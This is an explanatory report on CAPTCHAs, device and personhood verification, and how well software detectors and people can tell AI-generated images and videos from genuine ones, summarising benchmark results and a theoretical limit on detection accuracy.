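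Software could hardly compete with such wages. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a solver that cost $10,000 to write and was right 30% of the time would need more than 65 million attempts to become cheaper than hired labour. Websites rarely left a broken puzzle in place that long. A program that could read reCAPTCHA was reported in December 2009, and by late January the service had changed its images and the program no longer worked. The researchers concluded that careful websites could largely defeat solving software. Websites have an advantage because they can change the puzzle and force attackers to adapt, whereas spam filters have to adapt to whatever spammers invent. General-purpose models remove much of that advantage, because nobody has to write a new solver for each new puzzle.

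A CAPTCHA adds a small cost for spammers who hire people to solve it. The Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign sent about 12.4 million messages for each sale of roughly $100. If every message had required a solved CAPTCHA at $1 per thousand, the CAPTCHAs would have cost $12,400 per sale. But websites usually require a CAPTCHA only at signup, so spammers can spread its cost over everything the account sends before the provider closes it.

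### Checking the visitor instead

CAPTCHAs block some people as well as failing to stop bots. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that tests based on sight or hearing exclude people with sensory impairments, and hoped somebody would find a test based on understanding text. Websites usually offer an audio version instead. *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (2010) found that audio CAPTCHAs were especially hard for people, and that non-native speakers of English were slower and less accurate on puzzles that relied on English. In the study by Searles and colleagues, solving time rose on average by 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would take about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old.

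Google had already begun to rely less on the puzzles. By 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had described reCAPTCHA as a risk analysis engine in which the distorted word was one clue among many. The later reCAPTCHA v3 sets no puzzle and instead tracks how a visitor uses the website. It gives the website's owner a risk score, and the owner decides what to do with suspicious visitors.

Tracking visitors spares most of them the puzzles. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), which followed more than 3,600 users of reCAPTCHA v2 for 13 months, criticised its tracking cookies and estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on its puzzles. Google says it doesn't use reCAPTCHA data for personalised advertising, but people who regularly delete their cookies still look more like bots. Plesner and colleagues warned that people without a convincing history could be locked out of important services. Websites often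 give such visitors the old image puzzles instead, which bots can now solve.

Device attestation relies on proof that a phone or computer is genuine, so it needs no browsing history. Apple introduced a version called Private Access Tokens in 2022. When a website requests a token, the device uses a key in its security chip to prove to Apple that it is genuine. Apple confirms this to another company, such as Cloudflare, which signs a token without being able to link it to the device. The browser passes the token to the website, which checks the signature and lets the visitor in. The process doesn't show Apple which website the person is visiting or reveal the person's identity to the website.

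The token shows only that the device is genuine. A fraudster can buy many second-hand phones, and an AI agent may be running on its owner's laptop. Device makers would also gain a say in who can use the web. In 2023, Google proposed a similar system for browsers, Web Environment Integrity. It dropped the proposal within months, after rival browser makers and others objected that websites could use it to shut out unusual browsers. Defenders of attestation reply that websites can keep another way in for people without a token. But bots can use it too, so a website under heavy attack has a reason to close it.

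Other proposals try to verify that a person is behind the device. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues suggested in *Personhood Credentials* (2024) that a trusted body, such as a government, could issue one credential to each person. Holders could prove to a website that they had one without revealing their identity, and would appear under a different pseudonym on each website. People could still rent out their credentials, as they now sell their time to solve puzzles. But a website could permanently ban a misused credential, so a fraudster would have to find another person after each ban.

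World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises so that nobody can enrol twice. Kenya suspended the scanning in 2023, and Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop in 2024, partly over concerns about how people had given consent. World says that by default it deletes the images and keeps only encrypted codes derived from them. But nobody can replace an iris the way they can change a leaked password. Anyone unable or unwilling to enrol would also lose access to any website that accepted no other proof.

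Websites may also be wrong to ask for proof of personhood when people send AI agents to shop or book tickets for them. OpenAI's agent signs its requests so that websites can recognise it, much as mail servers sign email. Signing helps a website decide how to treat agents that identify themselves, but it does nothing about agents that pose as people.

### What a website can do that a picture viewer cannot

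Like a CAPTCHA, checking a picture for artifacts relies on people doing something better than machines. It works only while generators make mistakes that people can see. Once software could solve one type of CAPTCHA, website owners could switch to another. Viewers can't switch tests, because the forger decides what the picture shows and can leave out details that might reveal a mistake, such as hands or lettering.

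Websites can also limit attempts. Many forums in Motoyama and colleagues' study blocked an internet address after five to seven wrong answers. A bot that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 7% chance of passing in seven tries. A forger who tests pictures at home faces no such limit. Website operators can also track results across many visitors, so they may notice a solver when the overall success rate changes.

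A website's mistakes are also less serious. If it mistakes a person for a bot, it can set another puzzle and the person loses perhaps 20 seconds, whereas a viewer who dismisses a genuine photograph as AI-made may never find out.

Attestation is harder to apply to pictures. A website can request a token from the visitor's phone during the visit, but people usually see a picture long after it left the device that made it, and after it has been copied more than once. To attest to a photograph, the camera would have to sign it when it is taken, and the signature would have to survive every later copy.

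Viewers have more time than websites to catch a fake. A bot that gets past a CAPTCHA gets its account immediately, and a better puzzle the next day doesn't remove that account. A fake picture stays online, where people can run newer detectors on it and search for its sources, and the forger cannot improve the copies that have already spread. The extra time helps a court or a historian more than it helps people who have to decide within an hour whether to believe a picture.

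## Detectors that judge an image from its pixels

A pixel detector gives each image a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is that AI made or edited it. A checking site then turns the score into a verdict, often by flagging everything above 0.5. The detector learns from labelled examples which features separate real images from AI-made or edited ones, and it relies on faint statistical patterns that most forgers never notice.

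### How a detector learns

The detector is a neural network trained on real photographs and AI images. For each image, it outputs p, its estimate of the probability that the image came from AI. The training software then calculates a penalty, which is −ln(p) for an AI image and −ln(1 − p) for a photograph. A photograph with p = 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.11, and one with p = 0.9 gets a penalty of 2.30. The software adjusts the network slightly to reduce the total penalty and repeats this over thousands or millions of images, without anyone specifying what the network should look for.

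Researchers have identified some of the traces that separate the two collections. Amanzadi, Dehghanian and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains*, describe several:

- Frequencies: many generators build a small version of a picture and enlarge it, which can leave faint repeating patterns in the fine detail.
- Texture: neighbouring pixels in grass, skin or cloth can relate to each other differently than they do in a photograph.
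- Noise: camera sensors leave a characteristic grain, and generators leave a different one.
- Reconstruction error: a diffusion model that takes a picture apart and rebuilds it reproduces its own images more exactly than photographs, so a small error suggests an AI image.

Many newer detectors start from a large vision model that has already learned, from millions of web images, to turn any picture into a list of numbers describing it. Amanzadi and colleagues ran each image through two such models, left both unchanged, and trained only a small classifier on the resulting numbers, using 30,000 photographs and 30,000 AI images. The detector that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SSAFE*, propose is simpler still. If f is the list of numbers for an image, the score is

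p = σ(w · f + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets only the weights w and the constant b.

### Why detectors fail outside their training data

A network learns whatever separates its two collections, even if the difference has nothing to do with AI. Grommelt and colleagues pointed out in *Fake or JPEG?* that GenImage, a widely used 2023 benchmark, stored its photographs as JPEG files and its AI images as PNG files. A detector could do well on it by recognising JPEG compression, and would then classify any fake saved as a JPEG as real.

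Even traces that do come from AI tend to be specific to particular generators. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* that a large vision model retrained without constraints memorises the fingerprints of the generators in its training set, and that these fingerprints soon go out of date. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), detectors trained on scientific figures from one of two closed generators, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Nano Banana, often missed figures from the other. Training on both improved most detectors, but that shows only that they could recognise generators included in their training.

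The subject of a picture also matters. Amanzadi and colleagues retrained one detector, which correctly classified 93% of the images from the familiar GenImage benchmark but 60% of those from Chameleon, a harder collection of unusually realistic pictures. Their own detector scored 83% on GenImage and 76% on Chameleon.

Social networks also shrink and recompress uploads, which discards the fine detail that holds many of the traces detectors use. Edited photographs are another problem because their content may come almost entirely from a camera. Older forensic software could look for a seam around the altered part, but newer AI editors leave no seam because they regenerate the whole image even for a small change.

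### The record up to 2024

In the 2020 paper *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues trained a standard network to detect images from one generator, ProGAN, and tested it on images from 11. It also recognised most images from the other generators, as long as they had blurred and compressed some of the training images.

Diffusion models made detection harder. *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) lists the method's average precision as 100 on ProGAN and between 66 and 76 on diffusion generators. A perfect score is 100, and guessing scores about 50. Lee and colleagues report that, after training on 288,000 images, the method recognised 98.2% of the photographs but only 11.6% of the AI images in a more recent benchmark. That benchmark comes from *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*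 (2025), which was prompted by reported accuracies above 95% and found much lower reliability in practical settings.

Video detectors have also been less accurate on unfamiliar material. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook ran with partners in 2019 and 2020, more than 2,000 entrants built software to recognise videos of people with swapped faces. The best entry was right about 83% of the time on the public test videos, but the best entry on videos that no entrant had seen was right only about 65% of the time.

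Chandra and colleagues built a test called Deepfake-Eval-2024 from fakes that circulated in 2024. They measured detectors by AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI image higher than a randomly chosen photograph. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Freely available image detectors had an AUC 45% lower than they did on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts.

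### Newer generators

The largest recent comparison, *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 detection methods, as released, on collections totaling 2.6 million images from 291 generators. It calculated the results from balanced samples of those images. The best detector, Community Forensics, averaged 75.0% accuracy, although one of the paper's tables gives it 78.0%. The worst averaged 37.5%. A detector called SAFE was right 99.8% of the time on one collection and 3.2% on another, so a good result on one test did not reliably predict a good result on the next.

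Average accuracy fell as generators became newer relative to the detectors, from about 79% on generators from 2020 and 2021 to 38% on those from 2024, although a few detectors remained nearly perfect on many recent models. Several of the researchers have addresses at ScamAI, the detector company that advertises 95.3% accuracy. The researchers compared free detectors but no commercial ones.

In *Fleet*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that detectors did even worse on images from closed services. Detectors that were almost perfect on GenImage did little better than guessing on the newest generators, and one recognised only 0.12% of the images from Google's Nano Banana Pro. The researchers then gave their own detector ten sample images from ByteDance's Seedream 4.0, and its accuracy on that generator rose from 20.4% to 73.1%. Developers can therefore adapt a detector quickly, but only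 after they learn that a generator exists and obtain some of its images.

Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, built a stricter test from 1.43 million images, made up of photographs and the output of 42 generators. They wrote the generators' prompts from descriptions of real photographs and applied the same limits on sharpness, size and content to real and generated images, so that a detector could not succeed by recognising different subjects or file types. They also made copies processed to imitate what happens to pictures online. On the hardest processed images, the best detector in its released form had an AUC of 0.550, and the best one they retrained on their own data reached 0.752. RINE, which scored 0.97 on GenImage, scored 0.44 here, slightly worse than guessing.

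Much of the loss came from genuine photographs that detectors flagged only after processing. Detectors are therefore least reliable on pictures that are old or have been forwarded many times, and the origin of these pictures is also the hardest to trace in other ways.

Other results in 2026 were much better. The simple classifier by Lee and colleagues was trained on only 10,000 images, and the AI images among them came from eight carefully chosen generators. It was right 96.4% of the time on a new benchmark of phone photographs, stock pictures and output from recent commercial generators. The detector by Giakoumoglou and colleagues had an average AUC of 0.974 on 14 generators that were absent from its training. Training on a varied set of generators clearly helps, and so does building on a strong vision model. But Lee and colleagues built their own benchmark and took its AI images from collections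 of generator output, which are easier to judge than pictures people have shared as evidence for a news story.

### Fakes that people shared

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of such pictures. Software regularly searches news outlets, fact-checking sites and social posts for suspected fakes, and people then check the evidence for each image, such as the creator's admission, the original photograph or a published investigation. The October 2026 release has 600 AI-made or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects.

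They tested 24 detectors of three kinds. Visual detectors are the networks described so far. General multimodal models, such as Google's Gemini, take in both pictures and text, and the researchers simply asked them whether each image was real. Forensic multimodal models are similar, but with extra training in detecting fakes. The averages were:

| Kind of detector | Number tested | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
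|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 10 | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Forensic multimodal | 6 | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| General multimodal | 8 | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |

All ten visual detectors did worse here than their averages on eight earlier benchmarks. PE-518, built on a smaller version of the vision model that Lee and colleagues used, fell from 95.0% to 60.6%. A different threshold would not have fixed this, because its AUC also fell, from 0.986 to 0.566, which means it ranked fakes above photographs only slightly more often than chance.

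General multimodal models had the advantage of world knowledge. The Chinese model Kimi flagged a fake image of the Hollywood sign on fire, citing the sign's survival of the wildfire and irregularities in the letters and flames. GPT accepted the same image as real because the light and terrain looked right.

These models also used clues around the picture. Yu and colleagues tested 126 images both within the larger post and cropped to the picture alone. Cropping raised the visual detectors' recall by 5 points and lowered the general models' recall by about 13. On the 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a visible watermark, and text about the claim, the general models' recall fell by 45 points.

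Gushchin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They asked 18 open multimodal models about pictures mostly unrelated to news events, and the median AUC was 0.625, or 0.538 after processing. None of the 18 was as capable as the leading closed models, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, a general model probably helps more with a fake image of a disaster that would have made the news than with a fake photograph of a dented car.

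Small edits were the hardest to detect. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 edited images, and a detector succeeded on a pair only if it flagged the edit and judged the original real. On 17 of the 20 pairs, most detectors judged both images real. One edit removed two parked vehicles from a picture of a shopfront, and somebody submitted the result as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors got that pair right. Gemini, the best detector overall, succeeded on eight of the 20 pairs.

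Using several detectors recovers some misses. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 AI images that all ten visual detectors missed. The visual detector B-Free caught 79 AI images that Gemini missed. But when the researchers paired detectors of different kinds and flagged an image if either did, balanced accuracy improved in only 103 of 188 pairs. In the other pairs, the extra false alarms cancelled the gain. For 222 of the 600 fakes, at least three quarters of all the detectors labelled the image real, so a second or third detector often makes the same mistake as the first.

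The benchmark covers only fakes that somebody has exposed. Fact-checkers often expose them by finding a watermark, so pictures from open-weight models that add none are probably under-represented. Yu and colleagues also warn that the tested models may have been trained on some of these images, which would make their recall on new fakes lower than the table shows.

### What a flag is worth

The most accurate model in that test, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a recall of 60.0% and wrongly flagged 1.57% of the photographs. The table below applies those rates to 10,000 images at base rates of 1% and 25%.

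| | 1% are AI images | 25% are AI images |
|---|---|---|
| AI images | 100 | 2,500 |
| AI images flagged | 60 | 1,500 |
| Photographs flagged | 155 | 118 |
| Share of flags that are right | 28% | 93% |
| Share of passed images that are AI | 0.4% | 12% |

The first column could describe a website that scans every upload. Nearly three in four of the images flagged there would be genuine photographs, so the site could not sensibly remove pictures based on a flag alone. The second column is closer to the situation of a fact-checker, who mostly sees pictures that somebody already doubts. In that setting a flag is good evidence that an image is fake, but about one in eight of the images that pass are also fake.

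The same arithmetic works for one picture. A flag multiplies the odds that it came from AI by 0.60 / 0.0157, or about 38, while a pass divides them by only 0.984 / 0.40, or about 2.5. If a picture is equally likely to be real or fake before the check, the chance that it is fake rises to about 97% after a flag and falls to only 29% after a pass. The detector is therefore much less useful for confirming that a picture is real than for confirming that it is fake.

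The 1.57% comes from ten photographs out of 638, so the true rate for pictures like these could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 2.9%. At a base rate of 1%, between about 17% and 40% of flags would be correct. Estimating a low false positive rate precisely takes many thousands of photographs, and few benchmarks test each detector on that many photographs of the kind people doubt.

### Detectors sold to the public

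Commercial detection services vary more than their advertising suggests. Succinct Labs' *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* reports a test of seven of them in early 2026 on 1,563 genuine pictures and 7,815 that five generators had made or edited. Many of the fakes were the kind people use for fraud, such as receipts with doubled prices, cars with added damage and doorsteps with added parcels.

| Service | AI images caught |
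|---|---|
| TruthScan | 95.3% |
| AI or Not | 93.8% |
| Resemble | 81.4% |
| SightEngine | 48.9% |
| Illuminarty | 40.7% |
| RealityDefender | 38.3% |
| Winston AI | 36.2% |

Most services flagged few genuine pictures, but the rates depended on the subject. TruthScan flagged at most 4.5% of the genuine pictures in any category. AI or Not flagged about 10% of genuine food photographs, and Winston AI flagged 37% of genuine front-door photographs. Several services had more trouble detecting edits than wholly generated scenes. Winston AI, for example, caught 86% of the generated food pictures but 0.3% of the altered receipts.

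Succinct Labs makes cryptographic software and argues that people should prove which pictures are genuine instead of looking for fakes, so it stands to benefit if detectors fail. Even so, the two best services did very well on these images. Their results can't be compared with those of Yu and colleagues, because Succinct Labs took its fakes straight from the generators rather than from social media.

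Forgers can also use these services to test images privately. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *WildFakeToolBench* that image-processing tools based on public advice could make all six tested detectors miss AI images they had caught before.

### Are open-weight generators harder to detect?

Four studies that allow a comparison show no pattern of open models being harder to detect than closed ones.

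| Study | What it measured | Open-weight generators | Closed generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succinct Labs | Share caught, average of seven services | Qwen-Image 78.0% | GPT 63.4%, Seedream 60.8%, Grok 54.7%, Gemini 53.5% |
| Ren and colleagues | Average accuracy of free detectors | FLUX.1 [dev] 21% | Midjourney v7 24%, Imagen 4 19%, Firefly v4 18% |
| Gushchin and colleagues | Average AUC | 0.754 | 0.744 |
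| Giakoumoglou and colleagues | Average score of 12 detectors, out of 100 | Z-Image 66.5 | GPT-Image-2 67.4 |

Only the Succinct Labs test shows a clear gap between open and closed models. The open model was the easiest to catch, but the test included only one. Ren and colleagues list FLUX.1 [dev] among the commercial generators that defeat most detectors, but anyone can download its weights. The order can change for individual detectors. The detector that Giakoumoglou and colleagues built scored 83.4 on Z-Image, which is open, and 76.3 on GPT-Image-2, which is closed.

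Ease of detection varies much more between individual generators than between open and closed ones. In the test by Gushchin and colleagues, the open models Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo were among the hardest to detect. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which is also open, and Google's closed Imagen 4 Ultra were both easy to detect. Among seven open models in the hardest set, the average AUC varied by about 0.31 between generators, compared with 0.05 between kinds of subject.

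Public weights also help people who build detectors, because they can make as many training images as they like, on any subject, and know which generator made each one. Gushchin and colleagues used 33 open generators and nine closed ones. Community Forensics, the best detector in Ren and colleagues' comparison, was trained on images from 4,803 models, most of which its makers had downloaded from Hugging Face. They found that detection of unfamiliar generators improved as they added more models. Detectors that measure reconstruction error can also use parts of the generator itself. With a closed service, researchers must usually pay for each image, and the company may replace the model without notice.

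That advantage covers only published models, because detector developers cannot collect training images from a fine-tuned version that its owner keeps private. FLUX.1-dev SRPO, a published version of FLUX.1 [dev] that other developers trained further to produce more realistic pictures, suggests what might happen. DMID, one of the best detectors that Gushchin and colleagues retrained, had an AUC of 0.92 on SRPO's images but flagged only 35% of them at the usual threshold of 0.5. The detector could still pick up the traces, but the scores had shifted. Someone who knew about the new version could correct this by lowering the threshold, though doing so also affects the false positive rate. No large test yet shows how well detectors do on privately altered models, which release controls would have the most trouble reaching.

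### A mathematical limit

Better training data might remove many of these failures, but there is a limit to how well any detector can perform. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives this limit for text, and the same mathematics applies to images. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between AI images and photographs. TV is the largest difference, across all sets of possible images, between the probability that a generator's image falls in the set and the probability that a photograph does. It is 0 if the generator produces the same images as cameras with the same frequency, and 1 if they never produce the same image.

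A detector with a fixed threshold picks out one such set, the images that it flags. Its recall minus its false positive rate therefore cannot exceed TV. If the false positive rate is x, recall is at most x + TV, and it can never exceed 1. AUC is the area under the curve of recall plotted against the false positive rate, so adding up this maximum over all values of x from 0 to 1 gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

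If the total variation distance (TV) between photographs and AI images is 0.5, the highest possible AUC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. If the TV is 0.1, the highest possible AUC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, hardly better than guessing. At that TV, a detector that flags 1% of photographs can catch at most 11% of AI images. It would nearly always pass a picture, so a pass would be almost no evidence that the picture is real. An occasional fake might still contain an unmistakable flaw, because the limit applies to the images as a whole and not to each one.

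Current detectors are far from this limit. On the images that Yu and colleagues collected, Gemini's recall was 58 points higher than its false positive rate, so TV for those images must be about 0.58 or more, and the highest possible AUC at least 0.91. No visual detector in that study scored above 0.75. If Gemini recognised some fakes from its training, its result overstates the difference between new fakes and photographs. Even so, the failures of 2026 seem to come mostly from what detectors learned, and better detectors are possible.

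Sadasivan and colleagues expect total variation distance (TV) to shrink as generators improve. Applying the same compression to photographs and fakes can also lower TV but never raise it, because compression can remove differences between the two collections but cannot create new evidence for telling them apart. The limit on any detector's accuracy is therefore lower for a picture that people have forwarded many times than for the original file.

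Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that detection becomes possible again with enough samples. Unless the total variation distance (TV) between AI and genuine samples is exactly zero, the TV between a group of AI samples and a group of genuine ones approaches 1 as the groups grow. Suppose a poor detector flags 55% of AI images and 45% of photographs, and an account posts only AI images or only photographs. If the detector's errors are independent, software that calls the account fake when more than half of its pictures are flagged will be right about 84% of the time with 100 pictures and 98% with 400.

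This helps a social network that wants to find accounts posting only AI images. It does not help someone with a single picture, and cutting the picture into pieces adds no samples, because TV is already measured over the whole image. It also fails if the pictures in a group have different origins. An account with 99 genuine photographs and one fake looks almost exactly like an account with 100 genuine ones.

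## Spotting flaws by eye

People can also judge a picture without software, by looking for mistakes that wouldn't appear in a photograph. This is free, works on pictures sent in private chats, and doesn't require the generator's maker to add a mark. Advice has circulated since the first popular generators appeared in 2022, and it spread further in March 2023, when Midjourney pictures of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket and Donald Trump under arrest fooled many people. Those pictures had distorted hands and faces, and shadows that didn't match the objects casting them.

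### Five kinds of flaw

News sites, online forums and guides for the public give much the same tips: count the fingers, read any lettering, and compare shadows and reflections with the scene. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, collected these tips, studied pictures from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and sorted the flaws into five kinds:

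- Anatomical: extra or missing fingers, an unnaturally long neck, or bodies that merge in a group.
- Stylistic: waxy skin, very soft hair, film-like lighting, or one part of the picture sharper than the rest.
- Functional: objects that could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings, a backpack strap that melts into a jacket, or garbled lettering.
- Physical: shadows that point in different directions, or a reflection that faces the wrong way.
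- Sociocultural: scenes that are out of place, such as swimsuits at a funeral or soldiers in the wrong uniform.

The researchers marked the flaws in 218 of the harder images. Functional flaws appeared in 59% of them, anatomical flaws in 51% and stylistic flaws in 39%, while 9% broke the laws of physics and 6% were culturally out of place. When viewers explained their suspicions, 61% of their comments mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned objects or lettering. Functional flaws took longer to notice. When viewers had unlimited time instead of one second, their accuracy rose by 18 points on images with functional flaws and by 11 points on images with anatomical or stylistic ones.

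### Flaws that newer generators have stopped making

Some of these flaws have almost disappeared from pictures of faces. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), Guo, Jia and colleagues examined 100 faces from each of five generators. The table shows how many images had each flaw for three of the generators: StyleGAN2 (a face generator from 2020), Stable Diffusion 3.5 (an open-weight model from 2024) and GPT-5 (images from ChatGPT in 2025). The figures for earrings and glasses count only faces that wore them.

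| Flaw | StyleGAN2 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched glasses | Over 50% | None | None |
| Mismatched earrings | Over 50% | 20–50% | None |
| Misshapen teeth | 1–20% | None | None |
| Hair merging with skin | 20–50% | 20–50% | 1–20% |
| Overly smooth skin | None | Over 50% | 1–20% |
| Overly smooth hair | None | 20–50% | 20–50% |
| Too perfect overall | None | Over 50% | Over 50% |

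A different person labelled each generator's images, so small differences between columns may come from the labellers, although one researcher reviewed all the labels. Still, anatomical and functional mistakes mostly disappeared, while one stylistic flaw, looking like a retouched magazine photograph, became common.

Users can change that look. Companies tune their models to produce attractive pictures, but users can ask for an amateur snapshot, and if a model's weights are open, they can train it further to make its pictures less glossy. FLUX.1-dev SRPO is a published example of a model trained this way.

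The evidence is less systematic for subjects other than faces. Extra fingers are now uncommon in the output of the best generators. Lettering has improved too, and in March 2026 the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales published advice on spotting AI-generated invoices. Physical flaws were already rare among the harder images of 2024, so checking the shadows would have exposed few of those images. Better generators won't remove sociocultural flaws, such as an unlikely scene of a president kissing a rival, because these often come from what the user asked for.

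### How often people are right

Kamali and colleagues ran their main experiment on a public website from February to June 2024. They generated more than 3,000 pictures, kept 450 that did not look AI-made at first glance, and added 149 real photographs. About 37,600 people gave about 540,000 answers, correctly identifying 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs. These figures exclude 72 images that more than 90% of viewers got right, so accuracy on the whole set was higher.

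The website varied how long each picture stayed on screen. Viewers recognised 72% of the AI images after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty. Accuracy on photographs stopped improving after five seconds. Someone scrolling through a feed is closer to the one-second condition, and may not be wondering whether the picture is real.

Kamali and colleagues concluded that complicated scenes are easier to judge because they leave more room for mistakes. The averages support this only weakly. Viewers recognised 73% of the AI portraits, 77% of the full-body pictures and 76% of the posed groups, but only 73% of the unposed groups, which were the most complicated scenes. The difference is clearer among the most convincing images. The tenth that were hardest to recognise included 16% of the AI portraits but 3% of the posed groups. Portraits often have blurred backgrounds and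 few objects, which leaves less to check.

Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz aimed to show typical AI images rather than the most convincing ones. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 answers from 12,500 people in one week of August 2024. The AI images came from DALL·E 3, Midjourney v6, Stable Diffusion 3 and XL, Amazon Titan and an older kind of face generator. Players were right 62% of the time. They did best on pictures of people and worst on landscapes, and did worse than guessing when AI had replaced only one part of a real photograph.

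Only three of the quiz's 1,000 or so pictures fooled more than 80% of players, and all three were real photographs. The hardest, which 12.6% of players judged correctly, showed American troops in Afghanistan in unusual light, with a helicopter whose blades looked still because of the fast shutter speed.

Two later studies reached very different results. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people judged pictures of men and women and were right 54% of the time. Pavão had run each prompt several times in Midjourney v7 and kept the most realistic images. In Kim and Kim's *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 adults judged real portraits and versions of the same portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, and were right 85.2% of the time.

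The last column of the table shows how much a viewer's verdict of "AI" multiplies the odds that a picture is AI-made. The same calculation gave a factor of about 38 for Gemini, the best detector Yu and colleagues tested.

| Study | Generators | Choice of AI images | Right | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues | Midjourney, Firefly, Stable Diffusion | Best of over 3,000 | 75% | 2.9 |
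| Roca and colleagues | DALL·E 3, Midjourney v6 and others | Mix of easy and hard | 62% | 1.6 |
| Pavão | Midjourney v7 | Best of several | 54% | 1.2 |
| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o, Imagen 3 | Copies of real portraits | 85% | 5.9 |

These scores do not form a trend, because the studies differed in almost everything that affects the result, including the generators, the subjects and how the images were chosen. Kim and Kim also gave each person four practice pictures with the answers. Even similar scores can be a coincidence. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), 50 people with no time limit were right 61.3% of the time, almost exactly what Microsoft's players scored a year later on different pictures.

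People's ability to spot fakes by eye varies between tests, and newer generators are not always harder to spot. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which people often did no better than chance at identifying deepfakes. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, however, participants were right about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2, 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 78% with GPT-5 before any training. The researchers used the generators' direct output, so participants could use the glossy look as a clue. None of these experiments covered the leading still-image models of late 2026, such as Qwen-Image-2.1.

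### Choosing the best of many attempts

A forger can make many pictures and publish only the best. If four in five pictures from a generator have a visible flaw, someone who makes twenty can expect about four without one, and needs to post only one of them. The 80% flaw rate would therefore be a poor guide to how often the fakes people see online have visible flaws.

Kamali and colleagues measured how much hand-picking images matters. They generated at least 11 new images from each of the prompts behind 39 of their hand-picked pictures and tested all 482. The hand-picked pictures were harder to recognise as AI-generated than 84% of the new ones. For hand-picked pictures that viewers had recognised between 30% and 50% of the time, the gap in recognition rates was 31 percentage points.

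The researchers were not perfect judges either. For 21 of the 39 prompts, the most convincing new image was at least as hard to recognise as the one they had picked. A forger who picks images by eye will also discard some good fakes and keep some bad ones.

*LLaDA-Image* (2026), a paper by the developers of an open image generator, informally demonstrates the same effect. It includes a challenge to find the real photographs in a grid of pictures, and the next page explains that none of them are real.

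Kamali and colleagues thought that convincing fakes would be hard to produce in bulk because a person had to choose the images. Software may now be able to do part of that work, since a forger can use a model that recognises flawed portraits to discard them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave 19 AI models the portraits from the earlier human study. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for adults in their twenties, so people are losing their advantage here as they did with CAPTCHAs.

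### Video

Viewers have more to check in video. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) lists unnatural movements, extra limbs and inconsistent lighting as common flaws. Recent test results are still modest.

In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 18 real video clips and 18 AI clips made with Google's Veo 3, Lightricks' LTX Video and Wan VACE. They correctly identified 64% of the real clips, often mistaking nature footage for AI. They also identified 79% of the clips that AI had animated from a still image, 49% of those in which it had extended the frame of existing footage, and 43% of those it had made from a text description. Each method had only six clips, so one or two unusual clips could change its score considerably.

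*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a much larger test, with about 16,000 AI videos from four open-source generators and five closed providers, and about 1,800 real ones. Three people judged each video. Their judgements were right 60.3% of the time for AI videos and 71.9% of the time for real ones. They could also answer "uncertain", which counted as wrong, so these figures can't be compared directly with those from tests that force a choice.

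### Why some people do better

Age made the largest difference to accuracy among the people who judged the ChatGPT and Imagen portraits. Those in their twenties were right 88.5% of the time and those in their sixties 65.9%. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age for people using phones but only 0.2 for people using computers, perhaps because small screens hide fine detail.

The psychologists Isabel Gauthier, Jason Chow and Rankin McGugin built a test of how well people recognise AI faces. According to Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery*, from January 2026, the best predictor of scores was the ability to tell similar-looking objects apart, which also helps people find nodules in chest X-rays. Intelligence, experience with AI and skill at recognising faces did not predict scores. People who did well tended to do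 well again when they retook the test. Gauthier said the common message that people can't tell the difference is misleading, because some people can do it very well.

Kim and Kim found that people who reported more exposure to AI were somewhat more accurate. Their participants were 20 to 69 years old, and part of the link may come from younger people using AI more.

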